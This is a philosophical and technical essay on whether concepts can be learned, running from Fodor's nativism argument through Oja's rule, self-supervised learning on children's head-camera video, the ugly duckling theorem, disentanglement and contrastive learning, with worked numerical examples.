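Deigan accepts that learning a concept C requires testing hypotheses about Cs, but he disputes the claim that a learner must already be able to think about Cs to entertain such a hypothesis. That claim assumes that whoever does something was able to do it, which is false when luck is involved. Suppose Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and gets number 58. She drew that ball without having the ability to draw it. Similarly, a random process in someone's mind could produce a thought that the person had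 no ability to think.

Some cognitive scientists believe that people do search for hypotheses at random. Deigan uses a model by Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum (2012) of how children learn about magnets. In this model a theory is a set of laws, and a grammar specifies how to build laws, including laws with new terms. The search has four steps:

1. Start with a theory.
2. Replace a randomly chosen part of it with something the grammar generates at random.
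3. Compare how probable each theory makes the observations. If the new theory does better, keep it. If it does worse, keep it only some of the time.
4. Repeat, accepting worse theories less and less often.

A child might divide objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else, which neither attracts nor is attracted. She then sees things like paper clips, which stick to magnets but not to one another. A random change to her theory introduces a third class of objects. The new theory fits what she has seen better, so her search for a better theory tends to stay near it, and she comes to use it in thinking about new objects. She now has the concept MAGNETIC. Deigan argues that she did not have the concept when the idea first came up, because if she had run the search again, she would almost certainly have thought of something else.

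A critic might say that Cindy could draw ball 58 only because it was already in the bag, and that the hypothesis must likewise have already been in the child's mind. Deigan answers that the search builds hypotheses as it goes, just as a person can produce English sentences without having a stock of all the sentences they might produce.

It is harder to explain how the child tests the new theory. She has to work out what it predicts and compare that with her observations, which looks like skill rather than luck. Deigan compares her to a terrible golfer whose ball bounces off a tree and stops a foot from the hole. He can make the final putt, but that doesn't mean he was able to play the whole hole that well. Likewise, the child may be able to test a theory once she has stumbled on it, even if she couldn't come up with it again.

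This comparison works only if the idea stays hard to recover until the evidence confirms it. Deigan concedes that this is an empirical question and that some learners may be able to return to a thought after having it once. Such learners would get the concept by chance and confirm it afterwards. But even they would not have had the concept all along, and the whole process could count as learning under Margolis and Laurence's point about the cautious dancer.

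Fodor could still insist on a weaker sense of "able", in which a mind is able to think anything its machinery might produce. Deigan doubts that we would learn anything useful about having concepts from this sense, though he can't rule it out. His reply also doesn't help with learners that search in a fixed order, since luck plays no part in what they find.

### What a learner can express and what it has

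Rule and Piantadosi accept that weaker sense and argue that it makes Fodor's question pointless. Some very simple systems are Turing-universal, which means they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are Turing-universal too, partly because people can learn to use and reason about universal programming languages. If every concept is a computation, a Turing-universal mind can express every possible concept from the start, so its expressive power can't grow. Learning a concept must then be something other than gaining the power to express it.

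Rule and Piantadosi also question the inference that a concept has no parts if it isn't made of simpler concepts. A letter on a computer screen isn't made of smaller letters, but the computer represents it as a string of bits. The concept expressed by the verb "paint" might similarly consist of simpler computations that are not concepts and have no names in English. That would explain why philosophers can't define it, and the concept wouldn't have to be innate. They acknowledge that this answers the 1981 argument but not the 2008 one, which doesn't depend on whether concepts have parts.

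To answer the later argument, they treat having a concept as a matter of degree. They write T(c) for the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) for the information the learner still has to get from its environment in order to select c:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They explain this with four word processors that can express exactly the same texts but possess different amounts of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if somebody types it all in, so it possesses almost none of the text. A program with a single button that displays the whole book possesses almost all of it. A third program has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, which the user has to press in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so the user supplies log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. The fourth has a button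 for each of about 4,850 sentences, so the user has to supply far more. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits, but that figure comes from a natural logarithm. In bits it is about 52,400, so the program possesses about 91% of the text rather than the 94% they report.

A follower of Fodor could say that this concedes his point, since the learner could express the concept all along. The philosopher Georges Rey takes roughly this view of an account by the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, which Rule and Piantadosi summarise. Carey thinks that children first learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of empty words. They match the first few words to small sets of objects, then generalise the match, so that each further word stands for a set with one more object. She calls this bootstrapping, and argues that it gives children number concepts beyond anything they could represent innately.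 Rey replies that it makes more concepts available for use but doesn't extend what children could in principle express. Carey answers that in his sense even the most extreme opponent of innate concepts would agree that people possess all their concepts at birth, because nobody denies that development could produce them. Her answer is convincing about the word "possess", but as Rule and Piantadosi observe, she doesn't specify which analogies a child can consider. Until someone does, it is hard to say how much of the result was there at the start.

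### A lamp with two switches

A small example shows the difference between these senses of having a concept. A staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and is on when exactly one of them is up. A learner can think "the bottom switch is up" (A) and "the top switch is up" (B), and can combine thoughts only with AND, OR and NOT. Its task is to work out when the lamp is on.

It first tries A, which fails when only the top switch is up. It then tries A OR B, which is right except when both switches are up. So it adds an exception and gets (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), which means "exactly one of the two".

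| Bottom switch | Top switch | Lamp | A | A OR B | (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | off | off | off |
| up | down | on | on | on | on |
| down | up | on | off | on | on |
| up | up | off | on | on | off |

Before it saw the lamp, the learner already had everything it needed to build this concept. Two switches have four combinations of positions, there are 16 ways to divide these into "on" and "off", and AND, OR and NOT can express all 16. By Fodor's 2008 standard, being able to build the concept is probably enough to have it. But the same reasoning implies that a person who knows the alphabet has every novel. No part of the learner had stored or used this formula, and nothing made the learner more likely to think of it than of many others.

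The answer also depends on memory. Suppose the learner can hold only five symbols in mind at once. The formula has eight, not counting brackets, and no combination of A, B, AND, OR and NOT with five or fewer symbols is equivalent to it, so at first the learner can't think it. But the learner can form A OR B, which has three symbols, and name it E, then form NOT (A AND B), which has four, and name it N. The formula is now E AND N, which has only three. Rule and Piantadosi call this chunking and argue that it allows a learner with limited memory to gain concepts that it could not express before. Fodor knew about such limits but considered them theoretically uninteresting. That may be reasonable in a theory of ideal minds, but all actual learners have limited memories.

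We can answer more exactly with the measure of possession. If the learner initially treats all 16 divisions as equally likely, it needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits to pick one. The lamp provides one bit for each of the four combinations of switch positions. If we use the same code for the total, T(c) and R(c) are both 4 bits, so the learner starts with zero possession. If it then meets another pair of switches after this experience and gives "exactly one of the two" a probability of one half, it needs only 1 bit to select the concept, so it possesses 3 of the 4 bits.

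The learner started with AND, OR and NOT, and the example doesn't explain where those came from. The lamp tested the combinations, although it is only a circuit and has no concepts. Without the lamp, the learner could still have built all 16 combinations, but it would have had no reason to keep this one.

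## How detectors form without labels

The lamp showed the learner whether each guess was right. Other learners receive only examples, but some still develop units that respond mainly to faces, or learn to pick out separate objects in a scene. The simplest case has one unit with two inputs, and we can work through it by hand.

### One unit, two inputs

The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. As a rule for weights, this means adding rate × output × input after each example. On its own, the rule makes the weights grow without limit. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, derived a version that keeps them in check:

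Δw = ηy(x − yw)

In this formula, which contains no label, x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, η the learning rate and Δw the change in the weights. The output y is the sum of each input times its weight, as in the mushroom sorter. The term ηyx is Hebb's rule, and the term −ηy²w shrinks the weights faster the more strongly the unit responds. Oja thought this shrinking was physiologically plausible because the synapses of a real neuron might compete for something scarce, such as receptor molecules.

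Suppose the inputs are a mushroom's cap width and stem length, both measured as deviations from their averages. Each has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so mushrooms with wide caps tend to have long stems. The covariance matrix is C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

If the rate is small, the weights follow the average change, η(Cw − vw), where v = wᵀCw is the variance of the output. If the weights start at (1, 0), the unit responds only to the cap. Then Cw = (2, 1) and v = 2, so the average change is η × ((2, 1) − (2, 0)) = η × (0, 1). The stem's weight grows because long stems tend to come with the wide caps that already activate the unit. With a rate of 0.1, the weights move to (1, 0.1), then to about (0.99, 0.20), and reach about (0.72, 0.70) after 20 steps.

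The weights are approaching (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). There, Cw = 3w and v = 3, so the average change is zero. It is also zero at (1, −1)/√2, where Cw = w and v = 1, but the weights don't stay there. This follows from splitting them into a part a along (1, 1)/√2 and a part b along (1, −1)/√2. On average, a changes by η(3 − v)a and b by η(1 − v)b, so b always shrinks relative to a. Unless a starts at exactly zero, the weights end up along (1, 1)/√2 or pointing the opposite way. Oja shows that, for any number of inputs, the weights settle on plus or minus the direction in which the inputs vary most, as long as a single direction has the greatest variance.

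The unit now adds cap width and stem length with equal weight, so its output tracks the overall size of the mushroom. It has become a size detector, though nobody labelled any mushroom as large or small.

The teaching signal is in the brackets of Oja's formula. Once the weights have settled, yw is the best reconstruction of the inputs from the output alone, and x − yw is the reconstruction error. The inputs therefore take the place of the labels used in supervised learning. Nothing outside the unit detects size. The unit itself detected size imperfectly from the start, because cap width has a correlation of 0.87 with the sum of the two measurements, and learning made it more accurate.

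Oja also considers a unit that repeatedly receives the same pattern with different random noise each time. Its weights settle on the pattern (or its negative), so the unit responds most strongly to the noise-free pattern, which it has never received.

The mushroom example shows two limits of the method. A high output can mean "large" or "small" depending on the starting weights, so a user has to check which. Size may also have nothing to do with edibility.

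### Reading the answer off the data

A single unit of this kind can only add up its inputs. Networks with many layers can learn to detect more complicated things. They often do this by self-supervised learning, such as predicting a mushroom's hidden gill colour. Antikythera's *Learning* describes the version for images, called masking, in which the trainers black out random parts of a picture and the network fills them in.

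Nobody has to recognise what is in the data, such as a cat, to calculate a prediction error. A program can get the error for a picture by subtracting the predicted pixel values from the real ones. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the error depends on the probability of the word that really came next. If that probability was 1/4, the error is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if it was 1/2, the error is 1 bit.

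A simple example shows why predicting hidden parts would produce detectors. Suppose a wood contains two kinds of mushroom in equal numbers, and the learner doesn't know this. In one kind, 90% have white gills, 90% have a ring and 90% smell of almonds. In the other, 10% have each feature. Within each kind, the features are independent. The learner has to predict whether a mushroom smells of almonds from its gills and ring.

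The best estimate of the probability of an almond smell is 0.89 if a specimen has both features, 0.5 if it has only one, and 0.11 if it has neither. These numbers depend on how likely the specimen is to belong to each kind. With both features, the odds are 0.81 to 0.01 in favour of the first kind. So a learner that predicts the smell as well as possible ends up calculating something that separates the kinds, although it was never given the kind as an input or an answer. Specimens with both features or neither make up 82% of the total, and the learner could sort nearly 99% of them correctly by whether it expects an almond smell.

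Antikythera seems too quick to conclude that a network must have learned to recognise bananas, and to tell ripe ones from unripe ones, if it can fill in the masked half of a banana at the right ripeness. The network might do quite well by continuing the colour and outline from the visible half, without separating bananas from other yellow things. Training a network to predict favours detectors that help with prediction, but only a test can show which ones a particular network has formed.

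Whether data is free of labels also depends on who or what recorded it. A camera records pixels without recognising anything. But a description such as "has a ring" comes from a person who can recognise rings, and in the sentence "the death cap is poisonous" the last word is effectively a label. A language model that predicts this word is learning from a writer who already knew death caps were poisonous. Video is therefore a better test than text of whether detectors can form without labels.

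### Faces and cats in video frames

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes an early large test on video. At the time, researchers normally built face detectors from large sets of images labelled as containing faces. Le and colleagues instead took 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube, one from each video, and trained a nine-layer autoencoder on them for three days on 1,000 computers. The network had a billion adjustable weights. It was trained to reconstruct each frame, with a penalty that kept its activity sparse and encouraged it to group similar features together.

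Afterwards, Le and colleagues showed the network 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded its best accuracy at separating faces from objects. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, on test sets with the same proportions.

| Target | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best simple filter | Best unit after training |
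|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

For the simple filters, Le and colleagues used 100,000 random patches from the training images and compared them directly with the test images. The face unit also kept responding when they moved or rescaled a face or turned the head to the side. When they searched numerically for the image that would activate this unit most, the result looked like a face.

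These detectors are not very accurate. The cat unit beats a rule that always answers "no" by only about 10 percentage points. But their outputs vary with the target, even though the network had no information about which frames contained faces or cats.

Le and colleagues used labels only after training, to find the best unit, choose its threshold and calculate its accuracy. Luck in searching through many units and thresholds can't explain the main result, because the untrained network went through the same search and reached only 67.0% on faces. Le and colleagues also retrained the network after removing every training image in which a standard face-detection program found a face. The best unit then reached 72.5%, below the best simple filter, so about nine percentage points of the face unit's accuracy came from recognisable faces in the training data. This is the most useful of their controls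 because the labelled search was the same in both cases and only the unlabelled training images differed.

### Recordings from children's heads

People choose what to film for YouTube, so its videos are not a random sample of the world. A camera on a toddler's head records something closer to what a child sees, including many blurred frames and views of the floor. Orhan, Gupta and Lake, in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), trained networks on such recordings without labels. They found that a simple classifier, trained on labelled frames, could then use the networks' features to distinguish common categories in the child's surroundings.

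Orhan and Lake (2023) extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. They used 472 hours of video from three children between 6 and 31 months old, training separate networks on each child's recordings. Their best method gave a network altered versions of the same frame, such as different crops, and adjusted the weights to make the outputs more alike. The network therefore learned from disagreement between outputs, much as Becker and Hinton's network for detecting depth did.

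Orhan and Lake tested the networks on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places. They scored each network as a percentage of the performance of one trained by the same method on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. Networks trained on a single child's recordings scored between 64.5% and 69.7%, while an untrained network scored 18.6%.

Some of the structure was visible without any trained readout. For a given photograph, Orhan and Lake looked up the images that produced the most similar responses in the network. The wrong matches for an elephant included dogs, primates and other mammals, and those for a thatched roof included hay rolls, which have a similar texture. The untrained network mostly matched images by colour. The trained networks still had clear weaknesses. For example, they were more sensitive to the background than the network trained on ImageNet.

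The task scores depended more on labels than the face unit did. For many of the tasks, Orhan and Lake froze the network and trained one extra layer on labelled images to combine the network's features.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings to match the video with what people were saying at the time. The network learned what many of the words referred to. However, a parent who says "ball" when the child is looking at a ball is a kind of unreliable labeller, so the result is better evidence about learning from noisy labels than about learning without labels.

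*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) tried to get more out of similar data. It trained networks on videos that changed from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, roughly as an infant's vision develops, and the networks recognised objects more robustly as a result. Some of these videos were close views of single objects, so whoever made them had already picked the objects out.

### Finding objects by moving a patch

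Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used no labelled readout. They trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 young children. The network receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches of a frame recorded a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, and the patches give information about how they have moved. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

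To find an object, a short program changes the network's input as if one patch of the object had moved. It runs the network with and without this change and compares the predictions. Pixels that are predicted to move with the patch count as part of the same object. If the patch is on a cup, for example, the network should predict that the handle moves too but the table stays still.

In tests on real images, this method found objects about as well as some networks trained on large sets of human-labelled outlines, though not as well as the best of them. A similar program used a pair of images, like the views from two eyes, to judge which of two points was further away, and was right more than 90% of the time. A network trained on 132 hours from just one child did about as well on most tasks.

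Here people used labels only to score the answers, but they also wrote the programs that extract the answers. The program for finding objects is based on the idea that an object is something whose parts move together. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are innate to their learner, and suggest that evolution might have wired similar circuits into brains.

Aw and colleagues also tested how much each part contributes. When they kept the network but replaced the program with a simpler method of matching features, performance fell to about the level of other self-supervised networks. When they kept the program but trained the network by hiding equal shares of both frames, performance also fell. So the ability to find objects came partly from unlabelled video and partly from the program, a general instruction that the designers supplied. The program contains nothing specific to cups,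 and it can't find one without the network's predictions. The results don't cover the step from objects to named categories such as CUP, which the researchers leave for future work.

### Finding a detector and making one

Experimenters used labels in all of these studies, but the face unit did not depend on them. Its weights were fixed before Le and colleagues tested it, so it would have responded to faces in the same way without the test images. They needed the labels only to identify the unit, so a defender of the five-step argument can't cite them as evidence that the unit required labels to form.

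The measure of possession from the lamp example can quantify this. If the network had a million units, selecting one of them and one of 20 thresholds would take log₂ 20,000,000, or about 24 bits, as much information as the answers to 24 yes-or-no questions. That is very little information for a detector that works on raw pixels, and the rest was already in the network.

Labels contributed more in Orhan and Lake's tests. In one of them, the extra layer learned from about 2,900 labelled frames in 26 categories. Each label carries at most log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, so the labels could supply up to about 13,600 bits. Without the labels, the network had features from which a simple layer could build a cat detector, but not a finished detector. The labels were not enough by themselves, because an untrained network with the same labels and extra layer did far worse.

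An animal has no experimenter to find the face unit in its brain, so something else must connect that unit to what the animal does. Until then, the animal has a detector but not a concept, since a concept has to be available for thought or action. The connection may need very little information. Antikythera points out that a network with good general features can learn to recognise apples from one labelled picture, by setting the weights of a new unit to match the network's response to the picture. A taste or a pain might work as well as a label.

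### Whether prediction counts as supervision

So far we have counted prediction as unsupervised learning, because nobody has to label anything. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, counts it as supervised learning, which he argues is the central kind of learning in modern AI. In his view, learning is supervised if the learner has targets against which to score and correct its guesses, whether or not people supply them. In language models the target is a hidden word. In image generators it is random noise that a program has added to a picture and the network has to identify. Chess programs learn to predict how promising a position is, and their targets are partly their own later estimates.

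This could look like a trick of definition, since one can find some kind of feedback in almost any learning problem. Rothschild acknowledges this. He thinks the real discovery is that so many problems have a version that networks can actually solve, and he gives an example that doesn't. Networks that observe objects obeying Newton's laws still don't recover the laws. (An even broader claim, that all learning is supervised by the learner's built-in assumptions, is about inductive bias rather than targets.)

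Rothschild is partly answering Richard Sutton, who with Andrew Barto proposed the model of reinforcement learning that Figdor discusses. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton said that supervised learning, by which he means learning from examples of what one should do, "is not something that happens in nature". He said that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. In his view, animals only find out what happens and what follows from their own actions. Patel objected that Arctic hunters have to imitate their elders to learn how to catch seals. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the kinds of learning that people share with other animals.

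Much of the disagreement between Sutton and Rothschild is about terminology. Sutton says that prediction is one of the basic ways animals learn, and that a prediction can be right or wrong because the animal sees what happens next. Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, and suggests that brains may get their targets from the next moment of experience. Both would give much the same description of a squirrel that misjudges how far a branch will bend.

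Rothschild is right that the same rule changes the weights whether a mycologist or a camera supplies the target. But the source of the target matters for the homunculus problem, and Sutton's narrower use of the word preserves that distinction.

Premise 2 of the five-step argument was that whatever produces the signal needed to learn C detects C. If we use "supervised" as Rothschild does, this premise is false for much of supervised learning. The camera that recorded the children's videos supplied every target that Aw and colleagues' network had to predict, but a camera detects light, not objects. Premise 2 would be true in this case only if the network had learned only to predict light. If we use "supervised" as Sutton does, the premise applies only to learning from examples of the right answer. Even if it were true there, it would not apply to squirrels, because they learn their concepts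 in other ways.

A language model that can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones is weak evidence against premise 2, because it may have got the distinction from people who already had it. Rothschild arranges his examples by how much work it takes to produce the targets, and hiding the next word takes almost none. But the hidden word can still come from a source that already has the concept, as it does in the sentence about the death cap. Sutton made a related point when Patel suggested that predicting so much text requires a model of the world. He replied that language models only imitate people who have such a model. Patel may well be right that the networks end up with a model of the world, but that doesn't settle where it came from. The networks trained on children's recordings are much better evidence, although what they have learned without labels so far is mostly about objects,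 depth and broad visual similarity.

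## Which grouping of the data is the right one

A camera supplies targets for prediction without recognising anything, but it gives a learner no reason to sort scenes into cats and dogs rather than bright and dark. Any collection of examples can be grouped in an enormous number of ways, and critics of unsupervised learning argue that the data alone provide no basis for choosing among them. If they are right, something other than the data must lead a learner to the useful groups, and that could turn out to be another hidden source of supervision.

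### Four objects and sixteen classes

The physicist Satosi Watanabe formalized this problem in 1969. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

A class is any selection from a set of objects, including all of them or none. Two chanterelles, a death cap and a bicycle form 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes, because each object is either in a class or out of it. Four of these classes contain both chanterelles: the chanterelles alone, with the death cap, with the bicycle, or with both. Any other pair, such as a chanterelle and the bicycle, also shares four classes. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. So if similarity is the number of classes that two things share, and all classes count equally, a chanterelle is as similar to a bicycle as it is to another chanterelle.

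Nobody cares about the class consisting of one chanterelle and a bicycle, but this preference for some classes over others has to come from whoever does the sorting, because the objects don't determine it.

One way to choose a grouping is to give more weight to classes with short descriptions. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each class as the output of a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. A setting that works like temperature in physics controls how much length matters. At low temperatures the shortest program dominates. At high temperatures all programs count almost equally, so any two objects are again almost equally similar, as in the ugly duckling theorem.

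A rough version in English shows the effect. Suppose a class has a weight of 1/2 if one word describes it, and each further word halves the weight. The classes that contain both chanterelles are "chanterelles", "mushrooms", "things" and "chanterelles or bicycle", so their total weight is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.625. The classes that contain the first chanterelle and the bicycle are "things", "chanterelles or bicycle", "not second chanterelle" and "first chanterelle or bicycle", so their total weight is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.8125. By this measure, the chanterelles are twice as similar to each other as either is to the bicycle.

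The rule contains nothing about mushrooms, but the English vocabulary does, because English speakers who could recognise chanterelles named them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with the invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a long description, with a date in it, to define "green", even though "green" seems the simpler idea to us. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, presented Goodman's emerald and his own duckling as cases of a single theorem about how such judgements depend on language.

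Computer programs reduce this dependence but don't remove it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That amount may hardly matter for a million photographs, but it could decide the result when there are only four objects.

### Grams and kilograms

A real learner never treats all classes equally, because it has to receive its data in some form. Suppose it receives the width and weight of four mushrooms. Two are 2 cm wide and two are 8 cm wide, and at each width one mushroom weighs 10 g and the other 50 g. The learner splits them into two clusters so that the total squared distance between the mushrooms and their cluster's average is as small as possible.

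Splitting the four mushrooms by weight leaves each one 3 cm from its group's average width and exactly at its average weight, so the squared distances total 4 × 3² = 36. Splitting them by width leaves each one 20 g from its group's average weight, for a total of 4 × 20² = 1,600. The split by weight has a much lower total, so it is the better grouping by this measure.

If the same weights are recorded in kilograms, the split by weight still has a total of 36, but for the split by width each mushroom is 0.02 kg from the average, and the total is 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016. The split by width now has the smaller total, although the mushrooms haven't changed.

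Statisticians often avoid this problem by rescaling every measurement to have the same spread. Here, every width and weight becomes −1 or 1, so both splits have a total of 4. Which split the learner finds then depends on its random starting point. Using equal spread is also a choice, because it treats width and weight as equally important.

Oja's size detector has the same weakness. If its designer recorded stem length in millimetres and left cap width in centimetres, the weights would settle at about 0.05 for the cap and 0.999 for the stem, so the unit would detect long stems.

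*The illusion of unsupervised learning* rejects the whole category of unsupervised learning because of this kind of choice. It argues that clustering depends on the space in which an expert places the data, and that there is no good reason to call a human annotator's choices supervision but not the expert's.

### Factors that the data cannot separate

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of data is enough to settle the choice of units for one widely shared aim, learning a *disentangled* representation. In such a representation, each underlying factor that varies in the data, such as an object's colour or position, has its own part.

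Suppose that a mushroom's appearance depends only on its age and its wetness. Measure both as deviations from the average, in units that give each a variance of 1, and assume they are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Now define two other quantities:

u₁ = (age + wetness)/√2 and u₂ = (age − wetness)/√2

Each of these also has a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent too. They are the old axes rotated by 45 degrees, and a round cloud of points looks the same after a rotation. Anyone who knows u₁ and u₂ can calculate the age and wetness, and from those the mushroom's appearance. So a world in which u₁ and u₂ are the real factors would produce the same photographs, in the same proportions, as a world in which age and wetness are. A learner that sees only photographs cannot find out which world it is in.

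Locatello and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond Gaussian factors. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every other while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. One can do this by converting each factor to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. They describe the result as "perhaps unsurprising", since statisticians had known of similar problems for years.

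They also tested six existing methods, each with six settings for how strongly it encouraged separate factors. They trained every combination from 50 random starting points on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 networks. The images came from known factors, so the researchers could score how well each network had separated them. On average, the choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in scores, and method and setting together accounted for 59%. The rest depended on the random starting point.

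Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise a good network without labels, even after training. Scores that need no labels, such as how well a network reconstructs its input, showed no clear relation to how well it separated the factors. When they picked settings that had worked on one data set and tried them on another, with the same measure of success, the result matched or beat a random choice 59.3% of the time. When they changed the measure as well, this fell to 54.9%. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also points out that measures of success can differ on which representations count as disentangled.

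Even a network that represents u₁ and u₂ keeps all the information about age, which equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2. It only lacks a separate unit for age, and a simple extra layer could learn this sum from a few labelled mushrooms. The theorem also assumes that the learner receives separate images in no particular order. A learner could instead receive two photographs of each mushroom, taken before and after a shower. If the age is 1 and the wetness rises from 0 to 1, only one of the original factors changes, but u₁ rises from 0.71 to 1.41 and u₂ falls from 0.71 to 0. A learner that prefers descriptions in which few things change at once would therefore choose age and wetness, though this preference contains no information about either.

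Locatello and colleagues recommend using data ordered in time. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) reports experiments that recovered all the underlying factors from naturally occurring pairs of images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pairs carry information that single images lack, but someone or something still has to pair the right images.

### Which differences to ignore

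*Contrastive learning* depends entirely on such pairs. For images, a program usually makes two altered versions, or views, of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to give similar outputs for two views of the same picture and different outputs for views of different pictures. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes agreement between altered views as still the predominant principle in self-supervised vision. Orhan and Lake's networks, trained on children's recordings, learned from this kind of agreement.

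The common error formula works like a multiple-choice test. Given one view, the network scores its similarity to the matching view and to several others. The error is

−ln(exp(match) / sum of exp(score) over all the candidates)

If the match scores 2 and the two other pictures each score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and the error is 0.24. If the network gave the same output for every picture, the fraction would be 1/3 and the error 1.10. So to get a low error, the network has to discard the differences between views of one picture while keeping enough information to tell pictures apart.

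The program that alters the pictures doesn't recognise what is in them, but the person who chooses the alterations decides which differences the network learns to ignore. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that a network that has learned to ignore colour has difficulty telling red cars from yellow ones. They trained a standard contrastive network on photographs from 100 categories, then trained a simple classifier on its outputs to judge which of four orientations a picture was in. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time. When they added random rotation to the alterations used to train the network, this fell to 43.3%, and accuracy at recognising objects fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%. They note that, without labels, nobody could know in advance whether to include rotation.

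Xiao and colleagues' solution gives the network several sets of outputs, each sensitive to one kind of alteration and trained to ignore the others. When rotation was one of the alterations, this network identified orientation correctly 65.2% of the time and objects 80.2% of the time. The designers had to assume less about which differences matter, but they still had to write the list of alterations.

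In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) showed how much the pairing matters using videos in which a handwritten digit moved across a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a later image that shared only certain features with them. After training, they measured how well a simple classifier could recover the digit, the background and the digit's position from the network. Guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time for either the digit or the background.

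| What the two views shared | Errors on the digit | Errors on the background | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

When the views shared only the digit or only the background, the network learned almost nothing about the other. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the views shared everything and the network seems to have used the background as a shortcut and ignored the digit. So a designer can't avoid the choice by letting the views share everything.

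Tian and colleagues compare choosing views to choosing training data and annotations in ordinary supervised learning. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) makes the comparison more exact by giving a method for deriving, for certain kinds of network, the alterations to the data that would produce a representation chosen in advance. A designer who already had the target representation could therefore teach it to such a network without labeling any data.

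### Supervision in disguise

Several writers conclude that unsupervised learning does not exist. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, starts from the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible data, no learning method classifies unseen examples better than any other. To do better than chance, a learner needs prior knowledge or an inductive bias. Even classical methods assume, for example, that the underlying factors are independent or that nearby points belong together. He counts such assumptions as supervision, along with image alterations and the influence of evolution on brains, and concludes that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion".

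*Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* (Odaibo, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Odaibo argues that the data supervise the learner internally. An autoencoder, for instance, uses its own input as the label. Such a learner can represent the data's features, but it can't infer "cat" or "dog" until somebody labels what it has found, which Odaibo calls external supervision.

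These arguments show that learning needs a bias, but not that the bias does a teacher's job. The homunculus objection was that something must already recognise the target, and most biases don't do that. For example, measuring in grams rather than kilograms helps to separate heavy mushrooms from light ones, but the conversion is the same for every mushroom, so it doesn't identify the heavy ones.

One way to tell a general bias from a detector is to consider how each would work with different data. A program that crops pictures at random could help a network learn about cats from videos of cats and about mushrooms from videos of mushrooms. Labels for "edible" can't be reused this way, because they contain the answers for only one target. A general bias helps with many targets, and the data determine which of them the learner acquires. A detector provides answers about its target before the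 learner has learned anything.

Training can include category information to different degrees, and some supposedly unlabelled training includes nearly as much as labels would provide. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) compares ordinary views of one picture with pairs of different pictures from the same category, such as two aeroplanes with different markings. The category pairs gave better results on later tasks. But a person or a program has to recognise that both pictures show aeroplanes before pairing them. If every aeroplane is paired with other aeroplanes and never with a ship, the pairs provide the same grouping as the labels "aeroplane" and "ship", without the names. Tian and colleagues' network also had this kind of help when its views shared only the digit, because the researchers had assembled the images and controlled what they had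 in common.

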